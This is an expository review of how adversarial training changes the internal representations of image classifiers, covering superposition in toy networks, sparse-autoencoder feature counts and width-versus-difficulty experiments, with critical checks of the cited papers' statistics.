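# When robustness training makes internal representations simpler and when it makes them richer

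## What robustness training changes, and what "simpler" can mean

An attacker can often make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that few people would notice. Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool in this way by training them on such altered images with the correct labels. It also changes a network's internal representations, which are the patterns of activation that its layers produce in response to inputs.

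Researchers who measured this internal change reached opposite conclusions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They concluded that the robust versions pack fewer features into their layers, where a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, also trained ResNet-18. They found that 12 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its last hidden layer after standard training, and that more were needed after adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that some networks lost features and others gained them. They proposed that adversarial training adds features when a network has more capacity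 than its task requires and removes them when capacity is scarce. The idea is attractive, but some of the disagreement is surely about words, because these groups counted different things.

### Attacks, and training against them

An attacker adds a change δ to an input x, whose correct label is y. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and the size of δ is within a fixed limit ε, called the attack budget. If size is measured with the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel separately. With the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the overall length of δ, so the attacker can concentrate most of the change on a few pixels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A crude one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on pixels that run from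 0 to 1, cut that accuracy to 6.4%.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a penalty for wrong answers, small on average. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes within the budget and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum represents an attacker finding the worst allowed change to each input, and the outer minimum represents the trainer finding weights for which even that change does little harm. If the trainer could drive the whole expression close to zero, almost no attack within S would succeed.

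Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within the budget and computes the direction in which changing the pixels would raise the loss. It takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

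where α is the step size and Π is the pull back. For the digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. The training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and the next batch faces a fresh attack on the updated network.

Repeating the attack step matters because networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. There is no proof that PGD finds the worst case. The evidence is that when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the loss for each image ended at nearly the same value every time.

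Adversarial training makes a network only partly robust, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. A wide network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Accuracy under attack also doesn't show what happened to the network's internal representations. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits under three adversarial regimes and measured how far attacks displaced the last hidden layer's representation. Accuracy under attack and the stability of the representation could rank the same defences in opposite orders.

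### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential account of what adversarial training removes. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes every input to lower y·f(x) as much as the allowed perturbations permit. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction.

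Suppose one measurement of an image is +0.5 for every dog and −0.5 for every cat, another is +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, and an attacker can shift either by 0.03. After scaling, both features equal +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so ordinary training favors neither. Under attack, the first feature's score, y·f(x), falls from 1 to 0.94. The second feature's score falls from 1 to −2, so it now strongly indicates the wrong animal.

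Ilyas and colleagues supported the account with two artificial datasets. To make a "robust" dataset, they rebuilt each training image so that it produced the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. They started each reconstruction from an unrelated image, so that whatever the robust network ignored would carry no information about the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy and a fair amount of robustness. To make a "non-robust" dataset, they gave each image a small adversarial change toward another class and relabeled it as that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on them did well on the original, correctly labeled test images, so the imperceptible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

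Later work has qualified this view. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes attacks that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and do not use features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called "useful", since useful features ought to support good representations on their own. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network that discards non-robust features may be discarding parts of what people see, along with any meaningless texture.

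### Superposition and interference

These features are properties of the data. To count features inside a network, researchers usually treat each one as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for every neuron in a layer. A layer of N neurons has room for only N directions at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used tiny networks to show that a layer can encode more than N features if their directions overlap, which they call superposition. This works when features are sparse, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other. With two neurons and five features that were always present, the network encoded the two most important features and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it encoded all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

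Overlap has a cost, which is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature j as

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every feature i other than j

where h is the layer's activation vector, aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The term aⱼ is the true value. The sum is contamination from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with j. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon have an overlap of about 0.31, so if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at strength 0.5, the reading is 0.31 where it should be zero.

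On ordinary inputs, a network can use a negative bias to filter out small false readings. Gorton and Lewis describe how an attacker can coordinate these small contributions so that they add up. For illustration, if a hundred features each overlap the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, each contributes only 0.005, but together they move the target by 0.5.

Superposition is probably common in practice. ResNet-18 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes using a last layer of 512 dimensions, so the directions for its classes cannot all be at right angles to each other. But Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability. It is not necessary, so a network without superposition could still be easy to attack.

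### Counting features in a real network

In a toy network the experimenter chose the features and knows what they are. In a real one somebody has to find them, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's N activations as D numbers, with D larger than N, and to rebuild the activations from those numbers:

z = ReLU(Wh + b), h′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, zᵢ is the strength with which it is in use, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z:

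‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The penalty drives most of the zᵢ to zero on any given input, so only a few directions account for each activation pattern. Ideally, these directions match the features the network uses.

Bereska and colleagues use the SAE's output to compute a single number that measures superposition. They add up how strongly each feature fires over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives feature i's share pᵢ. The entropy of the shares is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the number of effective features is F = exp(H(p)). Dividing F by the layer's width N gives the measure, ψ = F/N.

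Four features with equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, so F = 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ falls from 2 to 1.3, even though all four features are still there. A drop in F after adversarial training can therefore mean that features have disappeared, or only that a few of them now have larger shares. The raw count can be much higher than F. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 SAE features were active and F was 5,600.

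The same weighting makes ψ differ from the original idea of superposition. Bereska and colleagues mention that a network might use 1,000 features and have an F of only 50. A layer of 100 neurons with those features would hold ten times as many features as dimensions, which is superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it. But ψ would be 0.5, which means no superposition on the newer measure.

F also depends on the SAE. If the penalty is too weak, a larger SAE splits single features into several, so F rises with the SAE's size. Bereska and colleagues therefore use F to compare networks under identical settings and advise against reading it as a literal count. In toy networks with known features, F correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94, which is good evidence that the measure works in toy networks but weaker evidence that it works in larger ones.

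### Five things "simple" may mean

A robust network may be simpler in any of several senses. It may use few features, as measured by F or another count. Its activations may vary along few linear dimensions, which is what Ramesh and colleagues counted. That number cannot exceed the layer's width, so it cannot be used to detect superposition. The network may need few parameters to do its job. It may produce a given behaviour with a small circuit, a subset of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour to a stated degree. Or it may be legible, meaning that people can tell what its parts respond to.

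The pentagon is enough to distinguish these. We can rotate it slightly so that no feature lines up exactly with a neuron, and compare it with a layer of five neurons in which each of the five features has its own neuron. We assume the features are used equally.

| | Five features in two neurons | Five features in five neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Effective features, F | 5 | 5 |
| Linear dimensions | 2 | 5 |
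| Non-zero weights into the layer | 10 | 5 |
| Connections that carry one feature in and out | 4 | 2 |
| What one neuron responds to | all five features | one feature |

The two layers have the same number of features. The pentagon is simpler by linear dimensions but more complicated by parameters, circuit size and legibility. Someone who used only one of these measures could conclude that the pentagon is simpler, more complicated or equally complex.

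Even "dimension" has more than one meaning. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) gives the example of a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because one number locates any point on it, but it spans three linear dimensions. A representation could become more curled up and have a higher linear dimension without encoding anything more.

Such splits also occur outside toy examples. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) reports that a robust language model used fewer SAE features on a task, but its circuit for that task was not uniformly smaller. Legibility is the least settled sense of "simpler". Researchers often describe adversarially trained image classifiers as easier to interpret, but Bereska and colleagues point out that having fewer features cannot be the general reason if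 some robust networks gain features.

### Two things "capacity" may mean

Capacity can mean layer width (the number of neurons in one layer) or parameter count (the number of adjustable weights in the whole network). Width limits how many features a layer can hold without overlap. Parameter count roughly limits how complicated a function the network can fit and how many training examples it can memorise.

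The width of a network's layers and its number of weights often change together, but they don't have to. Two adjoining, fully connected layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 weights between them. Widening both layers to 200 neurons doubles the room for non-overlapping directions in each and quadruples the weights to 40,000. Adding a third layer of 100 neurons instead adds 10,000 weights without making any layer wider. Pruning (deleting weights) can remove half of the weights and leave every layer as wide as before.

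This matters for reading the evidence because researchers usually enlarge a network by widening it. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden units in their digit classifier, and Bereska and colleagues also varied widths. Widening raises both kinds of capacity at once, so these experiments cannot separate the effects of the two. Task difficulty, the other half of the comparison, is defined even more loosely. It refers to how many distinctions the task requires, and experimenters usually vary it by changing the number of classes or switching to a harder dataset.

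### The rival predictions

Elhage and colleagues expected robustness to simplify representations, because a robust model would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. Gorton and Lewis add the rough rationale that ordinary training has to keep interference low only on average, while adversarial training has to keep it low in the worst case. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, describes a causal chain in which adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features, leaving fewer features to represent and so fewer that have to overlap. If this explanation is complete, the number of features should fall in networks of every size. Its weakest assumption is that nothing replaces the abandoned features, since a network could lose one non-robust feature and learn three robust ones in its place.

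Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more capacity than an ordinary one because it has to fit a more complicated function. In their example, a straight line separates two groups of points. Each point is then surrounded by a square containing every altered version of it that the attacker may produce. The line cuts through some of these squares, so a boundary that avoids them all has to bend.

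That argument concerns the capacity needed to draw the decision boundary and doesn't establish how many features the network will hold. A network might well use extra parameters to compute fewer features more reliably. So "robust networks have fewer features" and "robust networks need more capacity" can both be true, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other.

Bereska and colleagues propose that the direction of the change depends on a network's capacity relative to its task. Adversarial training adds features when capacity is spare, which they call the abundance regime, and removes them when capacity is short, which they call the scarcity regime. If they are right, widening a network while holding the task fixed should shift the change in F under adversarial training from loss toward gain, and adding classes while holding the width fixed should shift it from gain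 toward loss. A wide network that lost features on an easy task would count against the proposal, as would a narrow one that gained them on a hard task.

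## Toy networks in which adversarial training discards features

The expectation that robustness makes representations simpler comes largely from toy networks, which are small enough that the experimenter can list every feature in advance and check which ones remain after training. That makes them the clearest evidence on the question, but the fixed list also limits what they can show about networks that gain features.

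### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, an input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden layer of m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

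Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the layer. A negative bias b and the ReLU together set small false readings to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, and the experimenter can give important features more weight.

Without the ReLU, the loss would behave roughly like this, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the last sum over pairs of different features

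The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version, there is never a net benefit to representing more than m features. The ReLU changes that because, when only one feature is present, it sets negative false readings to zero without adding error. Two features can then share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, which is called an antipodal pair. This arrangement fails only when both features are present, which happens on 1% of inputs if each is independently present 10% of the time.

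In these toy networks, a column of the weight matrix has a length near 1 if the network represents the corresponding feature and near 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing this sum by m gives features per dimension. Like ψ, this is a ratio of features to dimensions, but it can be computed directly from the weights, without an SAE.

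### Why features compete for room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the hidden layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1, each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The total capacity across features cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so this kind of capacity is a share of layer width and is not directly related to parameter count.

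When the loss is at its minimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. Features that would lower the loss by less than this amount get no capacity, and features that would still lower it by more get a full dimension. Sharing also requires that each addition of capacity to a feature help less than the one before, which happens when features are sparse.

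Scherlis and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a small network with a squared activation in place of the ReLU. Let vᵢ be the importance of a feature, λ the going rate, and κ the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually absent and occasionally strong. For κ above 3,

Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

For example, suppose a network has two dimensions, κ = 5, and five features with importances of 1.2, 0.75, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.45. The going rate is then 1 and the features' capacities are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the network represents the first three features but not the last two.

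Scherlis and colleagues didn't study attacks, but their formula can be applied to them. Suppose an attacker can always reverse one of the features with importance 0.75, making it useless. Without that feature, the marginal value of capacity drops to 0.825 and the remaining features get capacities of 1, 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, so the network has lost one feature and gained two. But attacks also make interference between features more harmful. If we double this harm relative to the benefit of representing features, which is equivalent to setting κ to 3, sharing stops being worthwhile and only two features remain. Whether adversarial training adds or removes features therefore depends on which matters more, the freed capacity or the greater harm from interference.

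### How an attacker uses overlap

Suppose 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The attacker can leave the target itself alone and spread the budget evenly, changing each of the 50 by ε/√50. The target's reading then moves by

50 × 0.1 × ε/√50 = 0.1 × √50 × ε ≈ 0.71ε

All of this is error because the target's true value hasn't changed. A random change of the same length to the same 50 features would typically move the reading by only about 0.1ε.

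More generally, an attacker can shift a feature's reading by at most ε times the square root of its summed squared overlaps with the other features, before the bias and ReLU remove any of the shift. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for these overlaps. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, with d greater than m, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound is 400, an average of 4 per feature, so an attacker can shift a typical reading by about 2ε. If the features fit at right angles, the overlaps and the shift are both zero.

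Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing each input by up to 10% of the average input's length. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack on a small classifier. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and computes a score w·h for each class. To make class t overtake class s, the attacker has to raise (wₜ − wₛ)·h. For a change δ of limited length, the best choice is to point it along the direction that does this fastest:

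δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The attack therefore also alters the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to their overlap with wₜ − wₛ. PGD attacks matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored about 0. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin between the two classes, and a competent gradient attack should find that direction with or without superposition.

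Removing the superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attacks failed. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which class really had the most evidence. They also varied the number of classes per dimension, k/m, and measured accuracy under attack. An independent replication used longer training and a stronger attack. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

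| Classes per dimension | Original, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 2 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 100 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 30.1 |

Crowding reduced robustness in every column. The number of classes can't fully explain this, because in both sets of results ten classes in five dimensions were far harder to attack than eight classes in two. Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that a wider layer helps at the same level of crowding, but this looks less certain because the replication found a clear benefit only at four classes per dimension.

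The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. When correlations in the data pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement, 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another, compared with 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

The results are less clear in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the final classification step of vision transformers, a common type of image network. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. But Shi and colleagues point out that robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant. Widening the layer to reduce the overlaps changed what attacks looked like but did little to stop them, presumably because the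 attacker could exploit other weaknesses.

None of these experiments used adversarial training. They are good evidence that crowding can make a network easy to attack, but testing whether robustness training reduces crowding requires an experiment that trains a network for robustness and then measures its crowding.

### Training the toy network against attacks

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their toy networks. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

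Gorton and Lewis did it more thoroughly, with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. They trained networks at a range of sparsities, once in the ordinary way and once on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The attack added a little noise and then took a single gradient step, with a budget of 10% of the input's length. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. The average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust networks. (The printed formula for features per dimension divides by the 100 features, where Elhage and colleagues divide by the hidden units. This is probably a misprint, and it wouldn't change the direction of the result.)

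This is causal evidence, since the data and architecture were the same and only the training differed. But the feature count doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed antipodal pairs, and the robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others. Their robustness figures also rely on a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that training on such attacks can fail against stronger ones. This matters less for the feature count, which is calculated from the weights.

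### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi used the same layer sizes and relative budget to test which features adversarial training removes. The data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent robust and non-robust features. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90). The ordinary network kept all 100 features at 0.88 and 0.90.

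The feature amplitudes explain most of this striking match. In Elimadi's data, a feature that is present has a value between the sparsity S and 1 before scaling. At a sparsity of 0.8, strong features therefore lie between 4.8 and 6 when present, and weak ones between 0.16 and 0.2. A typical input has about six strong features present and a length of about 13, so the attacker's budget is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a weak feature can take. The weak features in a typical input have a combined length of about 0.7, so the attacker could erase all of them with roughly half the budget, but could not erase even one strong feature with all of it.

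The loss function also favors discarding the weak features. Under squared error, a feature with 30 times the amplitude counts 900 times as much, so all 70 weak features together matter less than a tenth as much as one strong feature. Keeping the weak features would therefore raise the loss if it interfered even slightly with the strong ones. Elimadi acknowledges that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes. A more informative experiment would reduce that ratio in steps to find where the exact match no longer holds.

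At the higher sparsities, ordinary training did keep features that adversarial training dropped. But the test for keeping a feature is lenient. Writing a feature into the layer and reading it back multiplies its value by the square of its column's length, so a feature with a column of length 0.1 counts as kept even though only 1% of its value comes back. Elimadi's later paper on circuits describes the dropped features as "predominantly non-robust", which is safer than saying they are "exactly" the non-robust ones.

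Elimadi also ran the experiment with 100 features of equal strength. The adversarially trained networks again dropped more features than the ordinary ones at all four sparsities. This version is arguably more revealing because nothing in the data made one feature less robust than another. The attack budget was only about 0.3 to 0.4, while every feature present had a value of at least 0.78, so the attacker couldn't erase any of them. The result is hard to explain by the proposed chain, in which the network abandons non-robust features and superposition falls as a result. It fits better with the idea that attacks make it more harmful for features to share dimensions, so fewer features are worth the interference they cause.

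Elimadi reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the retained ones, but the measurement is hard to rely on. The printed formula, WWᵀ, gives a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units, whereas comparing the 100 features requires the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. The mistake may be only in the write-up, since the text describes a calculation for each feature. Elimadi also normalised W before measuring overlap. If that means scaling every column to the same length, columns that were almost zero count as much as the others, even though they hardly affected the network's output.

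Even the clean result with strong and weak features leaves much superposition, because 30 features in 20 dimensions have to overlap. If the directions have length 1, the bound above implies that their squared overlaps add up to at least 15, an average of at least 0.5 per feature. That 0.5 equals the total in the example with 50 interfering features, so an attacker could still move a typical reading by about 0.71ε before any filtering.

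### When there is room for everything

Elimadi left out sparsities of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of network dropped most features, and of 0.98 and above, where both kept all of them. These exclusions make sense for studying a difference between the two, but the upper range helps show when adversarial training simplifies representations. Features that rare can share dimensions with almost no interference, so a layer of the same width effectively has room for all of them, and adversarial training no longer reduces the number kept.

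Actual width should have a similar effect. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are features, each feature can have its own dimension, and adversarial training has no unavoidable interference to remove. It might still suppress a feature so weak that an attacker could erase it directly. The toy networks therefore suggest that adversarial training should discard fewer features as room increases, and perhaps none when there is enough.

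The toy networks give no reason to expect a gain in the number of features represented, and they could hardly have produced one. The experimenter supplies a fixed list of features, and once ordinary training represents the whole list, the count can only stay the same or fall. This design therefore cannot show the gains that Bereska and colleagues found in some image classifiers with ample capacity. An image classifier has to compute its features from pixels, and there may be many possible features that it doesn't learn in ordinary training. The five-feature example suggests how adversarial training could add some of them, by making a fragile feature useless and freeing its room for robust features that were previously not worth representing.

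## Image classifiers of different widths on tasks of different difficulty

Bereska and colleagues tested the capacity explanation directly on image classifiers, which can gain features as well as lose them. They varied network width and task difficulty, trained the networks against attacks of increasing strength, and counted the effective features in each layer.

### The networks, the tasks and the count

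The simplest networks had one hidden layer. Some were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with 8, 32, 128 or 512 hidden units, each receiving input from every pixel. Others were convolutional networks (CNNs) with 8, 16, 32 or 64 small filters that slide across the image. These networks learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

Bereska and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task for an MLP with layers of 128, 64 and 32 units and a CNN with 16 filters in one layer and 32 in the next. These networks had to distinguish 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, either of MNIST digits or of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but is harder. The researchers also trained ResNet-18, their largest network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at widths from a quarter of the standard width to twice it.

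For the digits and clothing, the attack budget ε was 0 (ordinary training), 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and each PGD attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. After training, they fitted a separate SAE to each layer, with four times as many directions as the layer had units or filters. In convolutional layers they treated each position in the image as a separate sample, so an edge detector that fires all over an image counts as one feature. They computed F, the number of effective features, once on clean images and once on images attacked with the training budget.

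### Turning a slope into a percentage

Bereska and colleagues summarise each set of budgets with a normalised slope. They fit a straight line to F against ε and divide its slope by F at ε = 0. Suppose F is 40, 44, 48 and 52 at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The line rises by 40 per unit of ε, and dividing by the starting value of 40 gives a normalised slope of 1. Multiplying the normalised slope by a budget gives the fitted change in F as a fraction of its starting value, so training at ε = 0.3 adds 30% to the feature count. A normalised slope of −2 would mean 60% fewer features at the same budget.

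A straight line doesn't suit every case. In three-class tasks, F rose at ε = 0.1 and then fell as the attacks got stronger, sometimes to below its starting value. If F went from 40 to 52, 44 and 32, the normalised slope would be −0.8. The line would imply an 8% fall in F at ε = 0.1, when F had risen by 30%.

The fit also pools the clean and attacked measurements to increase statistical power. Two measurements of one network are not independent, so the reported errors may be too small. Attacked images differ more from clean ones as ε grows, which could change F even if the network's weights stayed the same. Only the clean measurements isolate the change in the network. The gap between clean and attacked measurements varied in ways that Bereska and colleagues could not explain.

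### What happened as difficulty and width changed

On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, sometimes doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it cut the number by up to 60%, with the largest losses in early layers. Across both architectures and both datasets, the normalised slope fell by 0.745 ± 0.122 with each step from two to three to five to ten classes.

Width had the opposite effect. Single-layer networks with 8 units or filters lost features at every number of classes, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes. The normalised slope rose by 0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log width. The table gives both trends in percentage points at ε = 0.3, assuming natural logarithms, as the ResNet-18 figures imply.

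| Change | Shift in normalised slope | Shift in feature count at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in number of classes | −0.745 | −22 points |
| From two classes to ten | −2.24 | −67 points |
| Doubling the width of a single-layer network | +0.15 | +5 points |
| From 8 units to 512 | +0.92 | +27 points |

So if a two-class network gained 30%, the trend would put the same network at a loss of about 37% with ten classes.

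These results show that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues interpret them as the abundance and scarcity regimes. They call the features added under abundance "defensive" and suggest that those left under scarcity may overlap less. "Regime" implies a sharp boundary, but four widths are too few to distinguish one from a gradual trend that crosses zero.

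It is also unknown whether the added features help make the network robust. F rises when a network uses its existing features more evenly, even if it learns no new ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one SAE jointly on an ordinary network and its robust counterpart, which could show whether the robust network has added variants of old features or replaced fragile features with different ones.

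The evidence for the difficulty trend is stronger for CNNs (p < 0.02) than for MLPs (p ≈ 0.09), and two-class MLPs occasionally had lower feature counts than three-class ones. The difference between datasets is probably only just significant. Slopes were lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST by a reported 1.467 ± 0.156, which would put the difference more than nine standard errors from zero, but the reported test statistic is −2.405 (p = 0.047). That statistic agrees with the reported effect size and implies a standard error of about 0.61, so 0.156 is probably either the wrong number or not a standard error.

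### ResNet-18 changed in both directions at once

On a single task, ResNet-18's earliest layers lost up to half of their features, its middle layers hardly changed, and the number of features in the last two of its four stages grew to as much as four times the original. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process low-level image statistics, which small perturbations can easily exploit, while late layers encode more meaningful properties that a network can safely represent in more detail.

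Narrowing the network eliminated the gains in the later layers, as the capacity explanation predicts. That explanation also predicts larger losses in the early layers, but at a quarter of the standard width those losses were smaller. Width seems to have controlled the size of the change in the early layers.

Bereska and colleagues calculate one slope for the whole network by averaging over its layers, weighting each layer by its number of parameters. In a standard ResNet-18, the last two stages hold about 94% of the parameters. If the initial layer and the first stage each lost 50% of their features, the second stage didn't change, and the last two stages each gained 30%, a plain average of the five would be a loss of 8%, but the weighted average would be a gain of about 28%. In the three-layer MLP, the first layer gets about 90% of the weight, and it lost the most features. Part of the contrast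 between the shrinking MLP and the growing ResNet therefore comes from the weighting, because the MLP's average mostly reflects its first layer and the ResNet's mostly reflects its last two stages.

The averaged slope for ResNet-18 rose by 31.0 ± 2.0 per unit of log width and approached 80 at double width. These numbers must come from much smaller budgets than the 0.220 for single-layer networks. At ε = 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times as many features, far beyond the fourfold maximum. The CIFAR-10 attack also took ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.078 from where the attack starts. If the largest budget was the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), a slope of 80 means a gain of about 250%, which is consistent with the layer-by-layer results. Doubling the width then adds about 67 percentage points, which is still much more than in the single-layer networks, though less than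 a hundred times more.

The trend is based on only four widths, although the appendix lists eight. The printed statistics are also inconsistent with each other under an ordinary regression. With four points, a t statistic of 15.7 implies that the line accounts for 99% of the variation, but the printed figure is 92.9%, which corresponds to a t of about 5.1 and a p-value of 0.036, not the printed 0.004. The weighting of the points may explain the mismatch. Wider networks did gain more, but four points are too few to establish much about the shape of the relationship. At the narrowest width the average change was close to zero, so in the ResNet-18 experiments the gain shrinks as the networks get narrower but does not become a loss on average.

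### How far to trust the feature counts

All of this depends on F, and the correlation of 0.94 that supports F comes from 100 toy networks. Each network compressed 20 features of decreasing importance into five neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. Bereska and colleagues calculated reference values from the networks' weights, then trained SAEs with 40 directions on the activations alone to test whether F matched those values. An alternative measure based on the size of the SAEs' weights failed badly, giving 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron when the expected values ranged from 1 to 4.

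Small transformers provide some support from outside the toy networks. F settled at about 12 features in transformers that reversed short sequences and about 10 in those that sorted them. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the layers below those sizes, F fell with the number of dimensions and performance eventually collapsed. This suggests that F was close to the number of dimensions the networks needed.

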